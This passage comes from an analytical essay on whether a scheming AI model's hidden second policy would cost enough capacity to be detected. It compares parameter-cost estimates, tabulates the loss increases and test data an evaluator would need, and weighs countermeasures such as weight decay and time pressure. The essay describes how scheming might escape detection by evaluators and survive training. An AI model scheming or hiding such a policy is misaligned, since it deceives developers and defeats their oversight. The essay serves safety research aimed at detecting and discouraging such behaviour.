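Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from how they change with network size. The language law always requires 18% more parameters, whereas storing 10 megabytes takes 40 million parameters in any network. The two estimates agree at about 220 million parameters, well within the range of sizes Longpre and colleagues trained. They diverge only when we extrapolate to much larger networks, and the language experiments don't show which assumption holds there.

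The language figure also includes the effects of imperfect sharing and conflicting updates in real training. The storage figure assumes that the network stores new information efficiently and without disturbing anything else. A real 10-megabyte second policy could therefore lower performance more than the storage figure implies.

Neither figure measures scheming, and both leave out the extra reasoning. If a scheming model has only one policy, the extra storage it needs could be smaller than either estimate, or even negative, as Hubinger argues.

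### When a cost is large enough to matter

Losing 180 billion parameters would have little effect on a trillion-parameter network, because parameters add very little at that size. In the English-only scaling law that Longpre and colleagues fitted, the capacity term for such a network is about 0.006. The table shows how much the loss would rise under three assumptions about capacity. In the middle row, Carlsmith's 0.1% is taken to mean losing one layer in a thousand.

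The last column shows how much test text an evaluator would need for the margin of error to be as small as the rise in loss. The calculation assumes the two models' losses on the same token typically differ by 0.3 and that these differences are independent.

| Assumption | Share of the parameters | Rise in loss | Test tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second language | 18% | 0.00046 | 1.6 million |
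| One layer in a thousand | 0.1% | 0.0000024 | 60 billion |
| 10 megabytes | 0.004% | 0.0000001 | 35 trillion |

An evaluator could easily collect 1.6 million tokens, but would also need a second model that is identical except that it doesn't scheme. Without one, the evaluator couldn't distinguish a small deficit caused by scheming from any other imperfection. Retraining the same network from a different random start would also change the loss slightly, and this variation could easily exceed 0.00046, so even the largest of these effects might be undetectable in practice.

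Training follows the slope of the loss, so it doesn't need a comparison model, and a tiny but consistent slope can add up over many updates. But even if a second policy makes the loss higher than it would otherwise be, there may be no slope towards removing it. The parameters it uses improve the training tasks only once the network has put them to another use. If the first small changes towards that use don't lower the loss, training has no slope to follow in that direction.

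In Howe and Wingate's experiment with copied vocabularies, training left a far larger avoidable loss in place. The penalty for a second copy was 0.15, about 300 times the rise in the table for a second language. The comparison with an unused policy isn't exact, because the network needed both copies to read its training text. But the experiment does show that training can leave the cause of a large avoidable loss in place.

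Training could also remove a second policy even if it doesn't reduce the model's capability. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. Parameters that no training example uses therefore shrink toward zero, even if the network has spare capacity. This would only work against a policy that has its own parameters, so it would do little against a model whose scheming relies on the same parameters as its ordinary work.

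Carlsmith suggests that developers could make scheming a greater disadvantage by putting models under time pressure, limiting their computation, or designing tests that are harder to tell from real opportunities. If scheming hurts a model mainly by requiring extra reasoning, even moderate pressure towards speed might be enough. Hubinger is doubtful, because developers build larger models so that the models can compute more. He cites a translation experiment in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new text. Carlsmith reports the reply that this experiment is less relevant to current language models because they don't fit their training data exactly.

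How much pressure would be enough depends on how strongly training otherwise favours scheming. Hubinger measures this in bits, where each bit doubles the odds that training produces a scheming model instead of an honest one. He thinks developers could perhaps overcome a disadvantage of 10 bits with fairly simple methods, while 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. He doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth. The language results can't settle this, because they measure parameters and prediction loss, and nobody knows how to convert either into the probability that training produces a scheming model.
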